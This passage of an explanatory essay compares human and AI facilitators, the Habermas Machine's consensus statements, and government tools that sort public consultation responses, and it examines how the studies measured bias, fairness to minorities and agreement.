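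This comparison shows more about skill than about bias. Neither kind of facilitator had any information about the cities, so neither had much reason to favour any of them. Each of the 70 human facilitators also ran only one group, so we can't separate a facilitator's influence from the group's own peculiarities. The human facilitators were ordinary participants from the same online pool, and a trained professional might have matched the model at drawing people out.

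### A private conversation before the discussion

An AI can also influence a group before it meets. In a study by Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three discussed one of three policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some participants first spent seven minutes with an AI that asked about their view, what they really knew and how an opponent might reason. Others first answered similar questions alone in writing or watched an unrelated video.

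Opinions moved in the same direction and by about the same amount in all three conditions. The average shift was 0.73 points on a 7-point scale with the AI, 0.76 with the written questions and 0.79 with the video. The AI mainly made opinions change earlier. Before the discussion began, 30% of those who had talked to it had changed their rating, compared with 17% of those who had watched the video.

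Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer people, which seems fair for an AI designed to ask questions rather than argue. But the AI did not take part in the group discussion, so it could not restate proposals or decide whom to call on. The researchers also report that discussions were better after the AI conversations. However, the same model, Google's Gemma 4, held the conversations and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to the kind of reasoning it had encouraged. The researchers did check its scoring against another model and a sample of human judgments.

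### Why the human and AI figures measure different things

In São Tomé, leaders accounted for more than a third of the variation in groups' answers on many questions. In the charity experiment, a model moved one charity's share by at most 5.5 percentage points. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that people have much more influence than models.

Suppose five human facilitators always raise a charity's share by 6 points, five others always lower it by 6, and a model lowers it by 5.5 points in every group. The charity experiment's measure detects a shared bias relative to having no facilitator. Only the model would look biased on it, because the human effects average to zero. The São Tomé measure detects individual bias, so it would make the people look biased, since their results depend on who facilitates, but would miss the model's bias because all its copies behave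 alike.

The Yale experiment also measured a shift in the average, but its moderators were instructed to argue for one side, which the prompts in the charity experiment forbade. A 20-point shift in votes is not simply four times as large as a 5-point shift in money, because a vote changes only if a student switches options, while a charity can lose money when many people each give it slightly less.

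Status and time may matter too. The São Tomé leaders were prominent citizens who led face-to-face meetings, while the models posted in text chats that lasted five or ten minutes. The models were also small and fast or, in GPT-4o's case, old. A stronger model might be better at both including people and persuading them.

### An experiment that could compare them

A fair test would add AI models to the experiment suggested earlier for professional facilitators. Thirty professionals could each run eight groups, 240 in total. Another 240 groups could have AI facilitators, using models and prompts that an organiser might realistically choose, and 240 more could have no facilitator. Groups would be assigned at random and would all discuss the same question in the same format for the same length of time.

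The models and the human facilitators would each state a view on the question beforehand, so that researchers could check whether groups moved towards it. Participants would record their opinions privately before and after the discussion and then vote in secret, so no facilitator would report the result. Half of the groups could start with a majority in favour of a proposal and half with a majority against it, which would expose a facilitator who always helps the larger side.

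The gap between the average results of human-led and AI-led groups would show how far the biases shared by human facilitators differ from those shared by AI facilitators. Differences between one facilitator's groups and another's would show individual bias, and researchers could compare models and prompts in the same way. With 30 facilitators and 240 groups, chance alone would account for about 12% of the variation, compared with 27% in São Tomé.

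With 240 groups of each kind, the experiment could at best reliably detect only gaps of about 13 percentage points or more in how often groups choose an option. Reliably detecting a 7-point gap, like the one between GPT-4o and the human facilitators, would take about 620 groups of each kind.

Parisi and colleagues left out human facilitators partly because of the expense. Alsobay and colleagues found that American meeting facilitators typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. If 30 facilitators could each run eight half-hour groups in a day, their fees would total $45,000 to $90,000. A government or an AI company that plans to consult the public regularly could afford that.

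## Does a model or a person write the fairer statement of a group's common ground?

Drafters are easier to compare than facilitators, because a person and a model can each write a statement from the same written opinions, and the people who gave those opinions can choose between the two. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison with Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them less biased.

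### From private opinions to a group statement

The members of a group, usually five, never speak to one another. Each sees a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and privately writes a short opinion with reasons. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements meant to express what the group has in common.

Another model, the reward model, then uses each member's opinion to predict a score for how much that member would like each candidate. With five members and 16 candidates, it makes 80 predictions. The machine turns each member's scores into a ranking and combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that always elects the candidate that beats every other candidate head to head, if there is one. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), the machine does all this four times,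 and the real members rank the four winners.

The members next write critiques of the statement they chose. The machine drafts revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the chosen statement, and the members rank these revisions too. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the top-ranked revision. Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

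The explainer *Habermas Machine*, on the forum LessWrong, describes how the researchers trained the reward model. Participants ranked sets of four statements, and the researchers adjusted the model until its scores predicted those rankings. The scores have this meaning:

chance that a member prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A one-point lead therefore means a 73% chance, and a three-point lead means a 95% chance. The researchers also trained the drafting model on its own statements that participants had rated above 5 on a 7-point quality scale.

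### A small election

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are discussing the rule about campaign essays. Ana and Ben want the AI model to write the essay, and Chloe wants it to refuse. The machine drafts three candidates and predicts these scores, which are invented:

| Candidate statement | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write": the model should write the essay | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
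| "Write with a note": it should write the essay and add the opposing case | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| "Both sides": it should set out both cases and leave the essay to the user | 6 | 6 | 7 | 19 | 6 |

"Write" beats every other candidate two votes to one, so it wins the simulated election, although Chloe strongly dislikes it. "Write with a note" would win if the machine added up the scores instead, and "Both sides" would win if it protected the least satisfied member.

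Tessler and colleagues point out that adding up the scores assumes the strength of different people's feelings can be compared, and may reward participants who exaggerate. Rankings avoid these problems but discard the reward model's uncertainty. The model scores "Write" one point above "Write with a note" for both Ana and Ben, which means a 73% chance that each of them prefers it. If the model's errors are independent, the chance that a real vote would favour "Write" is only about 54%, yet the simulated election counts it as a certain win. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a future system could take its confidence in each prediction into account.

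### The machine's statement against a person's

The comparison with human mediators involved about 75 groups of six, according to the news report *AI mediation tool may help reduce culture war rifts, say researchers*. One randomly selected member of each group acted as the mediator and wrote a statement for the other five, who preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the person's 44%.

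Pearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes a summary of the study, which reports that people outside the groups also judged the statements and rated the machine's higher for quality, clarity, informativeness and perceived fairness. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* adds that the machine's statements presented the majority's position better than the people's did. Although the judges rated the machine's statements as fairer, those statements did not differ significantly from the people's in how well they included the minority's position.

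The machine had no clear advantage in changing opinions. Agreement within groups rose by an average of eight percentage points after the full procedure, which is like four people in 100 switching sides on an evenly split question. When participants read one another's opinions with no mediator, their views did not shift significantly. The LessWrong explainer reports that human mediators raised agreement about as much as the machine did. According to Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions*, opinions also moved markedly in groups where the person's statement had beaten the machine's. Whether a person or the machine mediated made almost no difference on this measure, and most of the rise probably came from the procedure of writing opinions and reading a joint statement.

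### How even was the contest?

The human mediators were untrained and came from the same pool as the participants. A professional drafter of joint statements might have closed the gap of 56 to 44. The format also left out much of what professional mediators do, because the parties never spoke to each other or to the mediator.

Length is a less convincing explanation for why readers preferred the machine's statements, because Data Phoenix reports that the preference remained after the researchers controlled for length. Length could have mattered because language models tend to write more than people, and readers might take a longer text for a more careful one.

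The machine's selection among its own drafts may matter more. Each person submitted one statement, while the machine picked the best of 16 through a simulated election based on its own predictions of members' preferences. Tessler and colleagues found that this step contributed most to the machine's high endorsement. Suppose that the machine's drafts and the people's statements varied equally around the same average appeal. By a rough calculation, the machine's picks would then win 56% of the time if the reward model's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.12 with members' real preferences, where 1 is a perfect match. The result is therefore compatible with a model that writes no better than an untrained person but can produce 16 drafts in seconds, whereas people needed several minutes for one.

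The human mediators received no critiques and had no chance to revise. This did not bias the 56% figure, which comes from the machine's initial statements. Participants approved of the machine's revised statements more than its initial ones, but the experiment can't show whether criticism would have improved the human mediators' statements as much.

The machine was also trained on feedback that the human writers didn't have. Its reward model was trained on the rankings of earlier participants, and its drafting model on the statements they rated highly. The source of the machine's advantage doesn't matter to an organiser who only wants the more popular statement, but it matters to one who wants the fairer statement, because the machine was trained to write statements that people would endorse.

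### Why the more popular statement may not be the fairer one

A preference test like DeepMind's ought to detect bias against a minority, but it can reward that bias instead. In a group of five where four people agree and one doesn't, one mediator might write up the majority's view and ignore the dissenter, while another writes a careful compromise. If everyone votes for the statement closest to their own opinion, the first mediator wins by four votes to one.

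The machine's advantage in presenting the majority's position fits this pattern, since a better account of what most members think should attract votes. This advantage doesn't prove the machine was unfair. If the minority's position was included equally well, the majority gained without any measured loss to the minority.

At a talk described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler and Bakker acknowledged that such a system risks putting majority opinions first. Chooi and colleagues trace part of this risk to the Schulze method, because it lets a slight majority override everyone else, as Ana and Ben did with Chloe. They would instead give every minority a limited veto. A coalition making up a share t of the group could block a statement if all its members preferred more than a share 1 − t of the candidates to it. In a group of five with 16 candidates, one dissenter is 20%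 of the group and would need to prefer more than 80% of the candidates, or at least 13, so they could block their three least favoured statements. Two dissenters with identical rankings could block six.

The number of similar candidates matters too. In an example from Chooi and colleagues, a language model writes 99 neutral statements that everyone regards as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects it, because that method treats the 99 neutral statements as one. Under the veto rule, the minority could block the insult.

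Chooi and colleagues tested their idea on simulated voters whose preferences were generated by ChatGPT. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of the veto standard. Statements that language models wrote directly as common ground did better, unless the model was poorly matched to the population. Simulated voters are weak evidence about real ones, but the results suggest that a statement drafted by a model can be fairer than one selected by an election.

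*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes another alternative to counting endorsements. The method calculates how unlikely a statement would be if a language model were writing on behalf of each member, then scores the statement by the worst result. A statement therefore scores well only if it fits every member. This would expose a mediator who ignored a lone dissenter, but the model judging the fit could misread the same people the mediator did.

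Neither measure accounts for how much people have at stake. Melanie Garson, an expert in conflict resolution at University College London, warned in the 2024 news report that some minorities may be too small to influence a group's statement but suffer most from the result. Spang and Coeckelbergh, in *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes*, call on the system's designers to take such differences into account. If Chloe were a candidate whose opponents could flood her town with AI-written essays, many people would give her objection more weight than Ana's mild preference.

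### How much weight did the minority get?

The DeepMind team checked the machine's statements for bias. They converted every opinion and every winning statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then estimated which mixture of the members' opinions best reproduced each winning statement. If four members want to lower the voting age and one doesn't, a proportional statement would take 20% of its mixture from the dissenter's opinion.

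The initial statements gave minorities weight roughly in proportion to their size. After the critiques, minorities received more than their share. One possible reason, according to Data Phoenix, is that the machine treats everyone's comments equally and the minority has more to criticise. Whether the extra weight is a bias depends on how the group's views should be combined.

These results are averages, so, as Chooi and colleagues point out, they don't guarantee a minority any influence in a particular group. If the machine gave a lone dissenter 40% of the weight in one group and none in the next, the average would be 20%.

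Embeddings are also a rough measure of fairness. They reflect a text's subject as well as its stance, so a statement that mentions a dissenter's argument only to reject it may still have an embedding close to that of the dissenter's opinion. The researchers partly addressed this by isolating the component of the embeddings that separates "yes" answers from "no" answers, and found that group statements usually fell between the members' opinions on it. The LessWrong explainer calls this kind of analysis "pretty ad hoc".

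The mixture test can only divide credit for a statement among the group's members, so it can miss ideas that the mediator added. In one of the study's examples, a group of five discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement leaned against compulsion and proposed that the government invest in other ways to raise turnout. The turnout proposal may have been a good idea, but none of the members had suggested it. Four of the five ended up agreeing that the government should not fine people who don't vote. The fifth still disagreed and had stopped contributing by the critique stage.

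The researchers also came closer to measuring harm by testing whether bias in the machine's statements affected how participants' opinions changed. They found no statistical relationship. This is reassuring, since a slanted statement does less damage if it persuades nobody. But opinions changed only modestly overall, so the researchers could have missed a small effect. A slanted statement would also matter if a company adopted it as a rule, whatever the participants believed afterwards.

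Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, disputes the researchers' claim that the machine can overcome mediator bias, because there is no agreed definition of bias. Palomo Hernández also notes that a language model generated the discussion questions from a few examples, and that the researchers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Removing them was a sensible precaution in an experiment, but the checks may not cover the most heated disputes as a result. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the goal of agreement is a choice, which a different prompt could change.

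These checks cover the machine's statements. To tell which kind of mediator was more biased, researchers would have to run the same analysis on the statements people wrote.

### Would the results hold in larger groups?

The researchers obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 participants representative of the UK population. The representative sample is useful because the 2,110 people whose responses trained the machine were a convenience sample with too few over-65s, so its reward model might predict older people's preferences less accurately. But the assembly used small groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports that when language models summarised 1,000 opinions at once, they represented people with minority views less well than everyone else.

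Tessler and colleagues propose keeping the groups small. A thousand residents could be split into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across all the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level.

Small biases could accumulate in such a system. If 30% of residents opposed a plan and were spread randomly across the tables, they would form a majority at only about five of the 100 tables. If each statement included only the majority's position, the opponents' view would almost certainly disappear by the next round. Giving minorities proportional weight would therefore matter even more here than in a single group.

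### Does a machine only seem objective?

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different concern in a May 2025 letter to *Science*, the journal that published the study. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, participants may trust the machine because they misunderstand how much its results depend on design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the models. Pearce quotes Cohen and Kugelberg as noting that different voting procedures can turn the same inputs into very different decisions, and that changing the model's parameters would change which statements it selects.

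The election with Ana, Ben and Chloe supports the point about voting procedures, because three reasonable rules produced three different winners. It is less clear whether an appearance of objectivity influenced the participants' judgments. It could have affected the 56% result only if participants knew or guessed which statement the machine had written. In a real consultation, the organisers would probably tell them.

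In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, asks whether people would judge identical statements differently if one came from a machine. Researchers could test this by showing the same statement to two sets of readers, telling one that a person wrote it and the other that an AI did. If readers rated it as less biased with the AI label, the label would account for the difference. Human mediators can benefit from a label too, as the officials who led meetings in São Tomé probably did.

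The DeepMind team do not seem to have published a reply to Cohen and Kugelberg. Their 2026 paper, first presented a month before the letter appeared, addresses some of the same issues. In it, they treat the voting rule as a setting organisers can inspect and adjust, and suggest showing participants the machine's predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes. This would make the design choices easier to see, but someone would still have to make them. The team give more attention to the opposite danger, that people will reject a good statement because a machine wrote it.

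### An old model and no professionals

Both parts of the Habermas Machine are versions of Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022. Tessler and colleagues describe the reward model as "relatively small and dated", but it predicted participants' rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model from 2024 that the researchers had prompted but not trained for the task.

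Today's models are far more capable than either, so they might predict people's preferences well without special training. Until someone tests this, a company that asks a chatbot to write a consensus statement can't assume that the 56% result applies. Its chatbot would probably write more fluently than the Habermas Machine, but it would lack the simulated election and the training on participants' rankings.

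No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with a current model or with professional mediators. The closest recent experiment is Hale and Gratch's *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), in which 164 people played an online seller in a quarrel with a buyer over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer. GPT-5 mediated some disputes, an untrained person mediated others, and the rest had no mediator. Human and AI mediators received nearly the same instructions, and both could see how much each side cared about a refund, an apology and the negative reviews.

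GPT-5 reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did, and suggested more trade-offs. Weaker evidence suggests that it also helped the parties find deals that suited both of them. A newer model therefore outperformed untrained people at a related job. But a dispute between two parties has no minority for the mediator to neglect, and these results don't show whether the mediator favoured the buyer or the seller.

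## Do staff or models condense public comments more faithfully?

The Habermas Machine processes a handful of opinions at a time, while a government consultation can bring in tens of thousands. Officials have to reduce these responses to a list of arguments, with a count for each, before anyone drafts a policy. Incubator for AI, a British government team, built a language-model tool called Consult to do this. While testing it, the team also measured how often the people who normally sort comments agree with one another.

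### Sorting by hand and by model

When officials sort comments by hand, they first read some of them and list the themes, or recurring arguments and concerns. For the campaign-essay rule, the list might include "free expression", "risk of propaganda" and "equal help for every candidate". A team learns the list, reads the comments and ticks the themes that appear in each one. Then somebody counts the ticks.

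A list of themes based on a sample of responses can leave out arguments that few people make. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends using 100 to 200 responses to create the list, according to its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). If 1% of people make an argument, a random sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of missing it, and a sample of 200 has a 13% chance. The team can add themes later, but only if someone notices that a comment doesn't fit the list.

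Consult uses all the responses to write its list of themes. According to DSIT's *Consult*, the technology department's public record of the tool, a language model first labels each response as for or against the proposal. It then lists the themes in one batch of responses at a time, merges duplicates and rewords any theme that takes a side. For instance, "This would muzzle campaigners" might become "effect on campaigners". Officials edit the list, and the model then assigns themes from it to every response.

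The version of Consult in that record ran on GPT-4o. Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* shows that in September 2026 the team was still testing Consult on a few live consultations, with a wider release planned for 2027.

### How to score one response

Suppose a reviewer reads a comment on campaign essays and ticks "free expression" and "equal help for every candidate". The model assigns only "free expression". Its recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that it found, is one half. Its precision, the share of its own themes that the reviewer also ticked, is 1. The F1 score combines the two:

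F1 = 2 / (1/recall + 1/precision) = 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67

A score of 1 means both chose exactly the same themes, and 0 means they had none in common. Incubator for AI calculates a score for each response and averages them, leaving out responses that neither side gave a theme.

If the reviewer and the model were swapped in this example, recall would be 1 and precision would be 0.5, but F1 would still be 0.67. F1 therefore measures agreement between the two and doesn't depend on which one is taken as correct.

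### The headline result

The 87,738 responses mentioned at the start of the report answered 17 questions in a 2025 Department for Work and Pensions consultation on reforms to health and disability benefits. Incubator for AI had its 125 reviewers check them in two phases. In the first, two reviewers independently checked each of 17,000 responses. They chose identical themes for 65%, and their average F1 score was 0.710. In the second, one reviewer checked each of the other 70,738. The reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73%, and the F1 score between Consult and a reviewer was 0.816.

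Incubator for AI concluded that Consult sorts responses at least as well as people do. The other evaluations give a more mixed picture:

| Responses | F1, Consult and people | F1, two people or teams | Source of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits, main consultation | 0.816 | 0.710 | Earlier phase of the same test |
| Benefits, campaign website | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 | Same phase |
| Water regulation | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | Same consultation |
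| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | 0.81 | Earlier, separate evaluation |

The main result, in the row above the campaign row, compares a score of 0.816 from one phase with 0.710 from another. The campaign row shows how such a comparison can mislead. It covers views on benefits that some people had sent through a third-party website, on which Incubator for AI tested Consult separately. In the first phase, Consult scored slightly below the human reviewers, though the confidence intervals overlap. In the second phase, its score rose to about 0.86. Comparing that with the reviewers' 0.48 from the first phase would make the tool look far more consistent than people, even though it scored no higher than they did when both were tested in the same phase.

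Between the phases of the main test, policy experts gave more feedback on the themes. Clearer themes should help reviewers agree with each other as well as with the tool. Agreement between reviewers might therefore have risen too, but it was not measured in the second phase because no two reviewers sorted the same responses.

### What happens when reviewers see the tool's answer first

Reviewers in the benefits test started with a form on which Consult had already ticked its themes, and they changed the ticks they disagreed with. They did this in both phases, so the ticks could have raised reviewers' agreement with each other as well as with Consult. But this raises agreement with Consult more, because a reviewer's answers differ from Consult's only where that reviewer made a change, while two reviewers' answers can differ wherever either of them did.

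Suppose two reviewers each leave 73% of Consult's answers unchanged, and they choose independently. Both will leave the same answer unchanged only 53% of the time. On the remaining responses, they agree only if they make the same change. In practice, reviewers tend to change the same difficult responses, which narrows the gap between their agreement with Consult and their agreement with each other. But a design like this can still make a tool look closer to people than people are to each other, even when its answers are no better than theirs.

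Ticks already on the screen may also anchor reviewers, as a number that a facilitator repeats may anchor a group. Still, an F1 score below 0.5 on the campaign responses means that reviewers often overruled Consult.

The Department for Transport tested its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) against people who had not seen the tool's answers and against people who had. CAT, which the department built with the Alan Turing Institute, runs several models on each response and assigns a theme only if most of them choose it. In the blind test, people sorted about 9,100 responses to 11 questions, and CAT's F1 score against their answers was 0.75. In live use, researchers corrected the themes CAT had assigned to 720 responses, and its F1 score against the corrected themes was 0.93.

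The live test used different questions and themes, so the whole difference can't be attributed to anchoring. Still, the scores changed in a way that suggests some anchoring. Recall rose only from 0.90 to 0.93, while precision rose from 0.71 to 0.96. This means people working alone often left out themes that CAT assigned, but people checking CAT's work rarely removed any.

The reviewers may have deferred to the tool, or seeing its answer may have made them more accurate by helping them recognise a theme they would otherwise have missed. To find out which, an evaluator could deliberately add some wrong ticks and count how many the reviewers remove.

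### Does the tool match people who work blind?

In the fairest comparison in the department's report, three trained crowd-workers sorted every response to eight questions without seeing CAT's answers. The report measured agreement using kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The workers' average kappa with one another was about 0.46, and CAT's average with them was about 0.50. CAT's kappa was higher on all eight questions, but never by more than 0.05.

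On another question, two of the department's own researchers scored 0.77 for agreement with each other, much higher than the 0.60 between CAT and the human analysis. The researchers' score is imprecise because it is based on only 50 responses. They had also written the list of themes together and discussed it as they worked, which gave them a shared understanding of the themes, while CAT had only the written descriptions. But real teams work this way too, so a department with experienced staff shouldn't assume that a tool will match them because it matches crowd-workers.

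An early test of Consult suggests the same. DSIT reports that the tool and two policy advisers each sorted 200 responses to each of three questions by theme, using a senior adviser's answers as the standard. Consult chose the same themes as the senior adviser 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. But the two advisers matched each other only 62% of the time. They also skipped responses, put labels in the wrong place or otherwise broke the procedure in 29 of 1,200 cases, while Consult made no such errors.

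Consult and the advisers were about equally good at telling whether a comment supported the proposal, agreeing with the senior adviser roughly 85% of the time. Errors at that rate, whether by a person or a model, can make opinion look more evenly split than it is, even if they are equally common on both sides. Suppose 80% of comments support a proposal and 15% of the comments on each side are misread. The count will show 71% support, because 12% of all comments are wrongly counted as opposed and only 3% are wrongly counted as supportive.

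### The water-sector claim

The British government made its boldest claim for Consult after an independent commission used it in a review of water regulation. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with "one or both" of two expert teams almost 83% of the time, while the teams agreed with each other 55% of the time.

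Consult could match either of two teams, while each team could match only the other. If agreeing means choosing exactly the same themes, a third team no better than the first two could have matched at least one of them up to 77% of the time.

The published figures are enough to work out a fairer comparison. Let x be the percentage of responses on which Consult and both teams all agree. Adding together Consult's matches with each team counts those responses twice, so:

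Consult's average agreement with a team = (83 + x) / 2

Consult matched both teams on at most 55% of responses, because the teams agreed with each other on only 55%. It matched at least one team on 83%, so the teams could have agreed with each other but not with Consult on at most 17%. Consult therefore matched both teams on at least 38% of responses (55 minus 17), and its average agreement with a team was between about 60% and 69%.

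That is still between 5 and 14 points above 55%, but the lead would be 28 points by the announcement's figures. If the experts were correcting answers Consult had already given, as in the benefits test, the test's design would account for some of the remaining lead.

### Rankings can hide a bias

Officials usually care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts, so the Incubator for AI also checked whether Consult and the reviewers would rank the themes in the same order. In the benefits consultation, a theme's position in the two rankings differed by half a place on average and never by more than three.

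The ranking test left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question. This was sensible because assigning a rare theme to a few more responses can move it several places in the ranking. But with 5,000 responses, a theme could appear in 240 of them and still be excluded. If 4% of participants warned that a rule on campaign essays would stop a model from helping people with dyslexia, the test wouldn't show whether Consult had identified that concern.

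The Scottish test, on cosmetic procedures such as fillers, had no such cut-off, and some themes moved by as many as five places. In the question Incubator for AI chose as an illustration, no theme moved more than one place, but the two most common themes swapped. Consult assigned theme A to 318 responses and theme B to 277. After the reviewers' corrections, A had 250 and B had 329.

For each theme, most errors ran in one direction, so they were mostly bias rather than noise. Reviewers removed theme A from 84 responses and added it to 16, while they added theme B to 70 and removed it from 18. The Incubator for AI found similar patterns on other questions and hopes to identify such themes early. Correcting one theme's description could fix dozens of mistakes.

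### Arguments that never reach the list

Reviewers in the Scottish test could also mark a response as "Other" if its argument was missing from the list. They did so 793 times, while Consult did so 47 times. Some of the reviewers' marks were mistakes, and some only recorded a negative tone. Even so, Consult was poor at identifying comments that didn't fit the list.

When the Scottish officials went back to these responses, they often found that Consult's original long list had included a theme that covered them, but the theme was missing from the final list. The officials themselves had edited the list over several rounds, so the model wasn't always responsible for the omission. They concluded that they should have trusted the first list more.

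The benefits test had fewer gaps, and reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of responses. That figure wouldn't include arguments folded into a broader theme, such as when a reviewer chooses "cost" for a comment about the cost of appealing against a decision.

In its blind test, CAT found 124 (75%) of the 165 themes that people had found. The share ranged from 57% to 85% across questions. About half of the themes on CAT's lists matched nothing on the human lists. Some of those may have been real arguments that people had missed, and others may have been trivial or invented. A language model decided which themes matched, which adds some uncertainty to both figures.

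Whether 75% is good depends on how many themes two human teams would share. The Department for Transport reviewed earlier research and found no case in which separate human teams had listed themes from the same comments and compared their lists. Two teams of officials might share 95% of their themes or 60%, so nobody can tell whether replacing the team with CAT would lose more arguments than replacing it with another team.

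### Tests for bias against groups of people

Staff or models might condense comments less faithfully when people write in an unusual way. Incubator for AI looked for this by comparing respondents who reported a disability with those who didn't. The F1 score was 0.819 for those who reported a disability and 0.815 for those who didn't. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.41% and 4.39% of their responses, so the list of themes seemed to cover both groups equally well. The figure was slightly higher, at 5.8%, for people who preferred not to answer the disability question.

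The Department for Transport used 3,612 responses to compare CAT's accuracy across age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language. Together these traits explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. However, the respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Only 7 had no formal qualifications and 11 were 70 or older, so the sample included few of the people whose responses a model is most likely to misread. The department also cites a study by Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao in which models' errors did vary with interviewees' characteristics, although not in a consistent direction.

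Equal accuracy for disabled and non-disabled people doesn't rule out political bias. If Consult missed half of all objections to benefit cuts, whoever made them, it could still be equally accurate for both groups. Researchers would learn more from a swap test, in which they rewrite the same comments to support the cuts, keeping their length and style, and check whether Consult detects as many arguments as before.

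### Summaries leave more room for bias

A table of themes at least shows that 4% of people raised an objection. A written summary may leave that objection out, and its readers won't know that anyone raised it.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested AI summaries of public opinions on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. For each question, 300 Americans wrote their opinions. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 750 summaries from sets of these opinions that varied in size, and six new participants rated each summary. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the ratings and used it to judge summaries by 18 language models. The models under-represented minority views, and the order of the opinions affected the summaries.

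The small model's judgments had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. The small model's errors may average out over thousands of opinions. But if it tends to score unusual opinions low regardless of what the summary contains, its scores will exaggerate how much summaries neglect minorities.

Part of the gap may also come from what the researchers asked, because the judge scores how well a summary captures one person's opinion. If a 20-sentence summary gave each view space in proportion to its support, a view held by 5% of people would get one sentence, and those people might well feel less represented than the majority. Whether that is unfair depends on whether a summary should reflect how many people hold each view or cover every argument.

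It is easier to see who has been left out of a summary of a parliamentary debate, because each speech has a named speaker. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise European Parliament debates. They extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker and compared it with the speech. Ordinary measures of summary quality can miss serious errors, since a summary that reports a speaker's opposition as support may still contain most of the right words.

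All five models tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate. They represented people who spoke languages other than English less faithfully than English speakers. All five also shared a bias towards left-of-centre parties, which they represented better than others. This gap arose mostly because the models left speakers out, and much less because they misreported them. A preference for left-wing views is one possible cause, but members of some parties may also give speeches that are easier to summarise.

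Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no difference. Speeches from the middle of the debate fared significantly better when the models first summarised each speech separately, noting its issue, position, argument and proposal, and then combined the notes. The gaps between parties and languages remained.

Tools for sorting comments already use similar precautions. CAT shuffles the responses before each run so that the same people's responses aren't always in the middle. Consult puts supporters and opponents in separate batches when it looks for themes. Its developers did this to improve performance, but it might also protect a small minority, whose arguments would otherwise share batches with many more from the majority.

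### The staff's own opinions

These studies measure models much better than they measure people. Both summarising studies evaluate language models, so they can't show whether an official would also skip the middle of a long debate or neglect minority views. The sorting tests include people, but mainly to see how often they agree.

The Department for Transport cites an experiment by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues that measured how consistently people and ChatGPT label texts. Crowd-workers agreed with each other on a text's label about 56% of the time, and trained assistants agreed 79% of the time. ChatGPT repeated its own label 97% of the time. That consistency doesn't show that its labels were correct, because a model that made the same mistake on every run would score just as well.

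Politics could easily affect how staff sort comments. The Scottish reviewers worked on the policy under consultation and knew which decisions the results would inform. One of them said Consult "takes away the bias" because its themes came from the responses rather than from officials' expectations. That is one reviewer's impression, and the Scottish, benefits and transport evaluations don't compare the themes reviewers ticked with the reviewers' own opinions.

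The benefits test could have produced such a comparison with little extra work. Its 125 reviewers made an average of more than 800 judgments each. If they had been assigned responses at random and had stated their views on the reforms beforehand, Incubator for AI could have checked whether supporters of the reforms ticked fewer objections. After 800 judgments, a reviewer who found objections in 15% of responses would stand out clearly from colleagues who found them in 20%. The reviewers would have had to work without seeing Consult's ticks, which would otherwise have pulled them all towards the same answers.

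People also decide which comments go through the tool. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, 96% of them through campaigns. Consult helped to find themes in answers to the commission's questionnaire, while policy experts individually read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and charities had sent in their own format. Those submissions were probably more detailed and harder to sort, but the choice gave organisations a closer reading than most members of the public received. An F1 score would not measure that difference.

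## How much do the people who draft the final text decide?

Someone still has to turn an accurate list of themes into a rule, either by writing options for a vote or by drafting the finished text. Voters can choose only among the options they receive. Plott and Levine (1978) showed in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* how much power this can give the person who prepares the options, partly by using that power on their own flying club.

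### How an agenda can settle a vote

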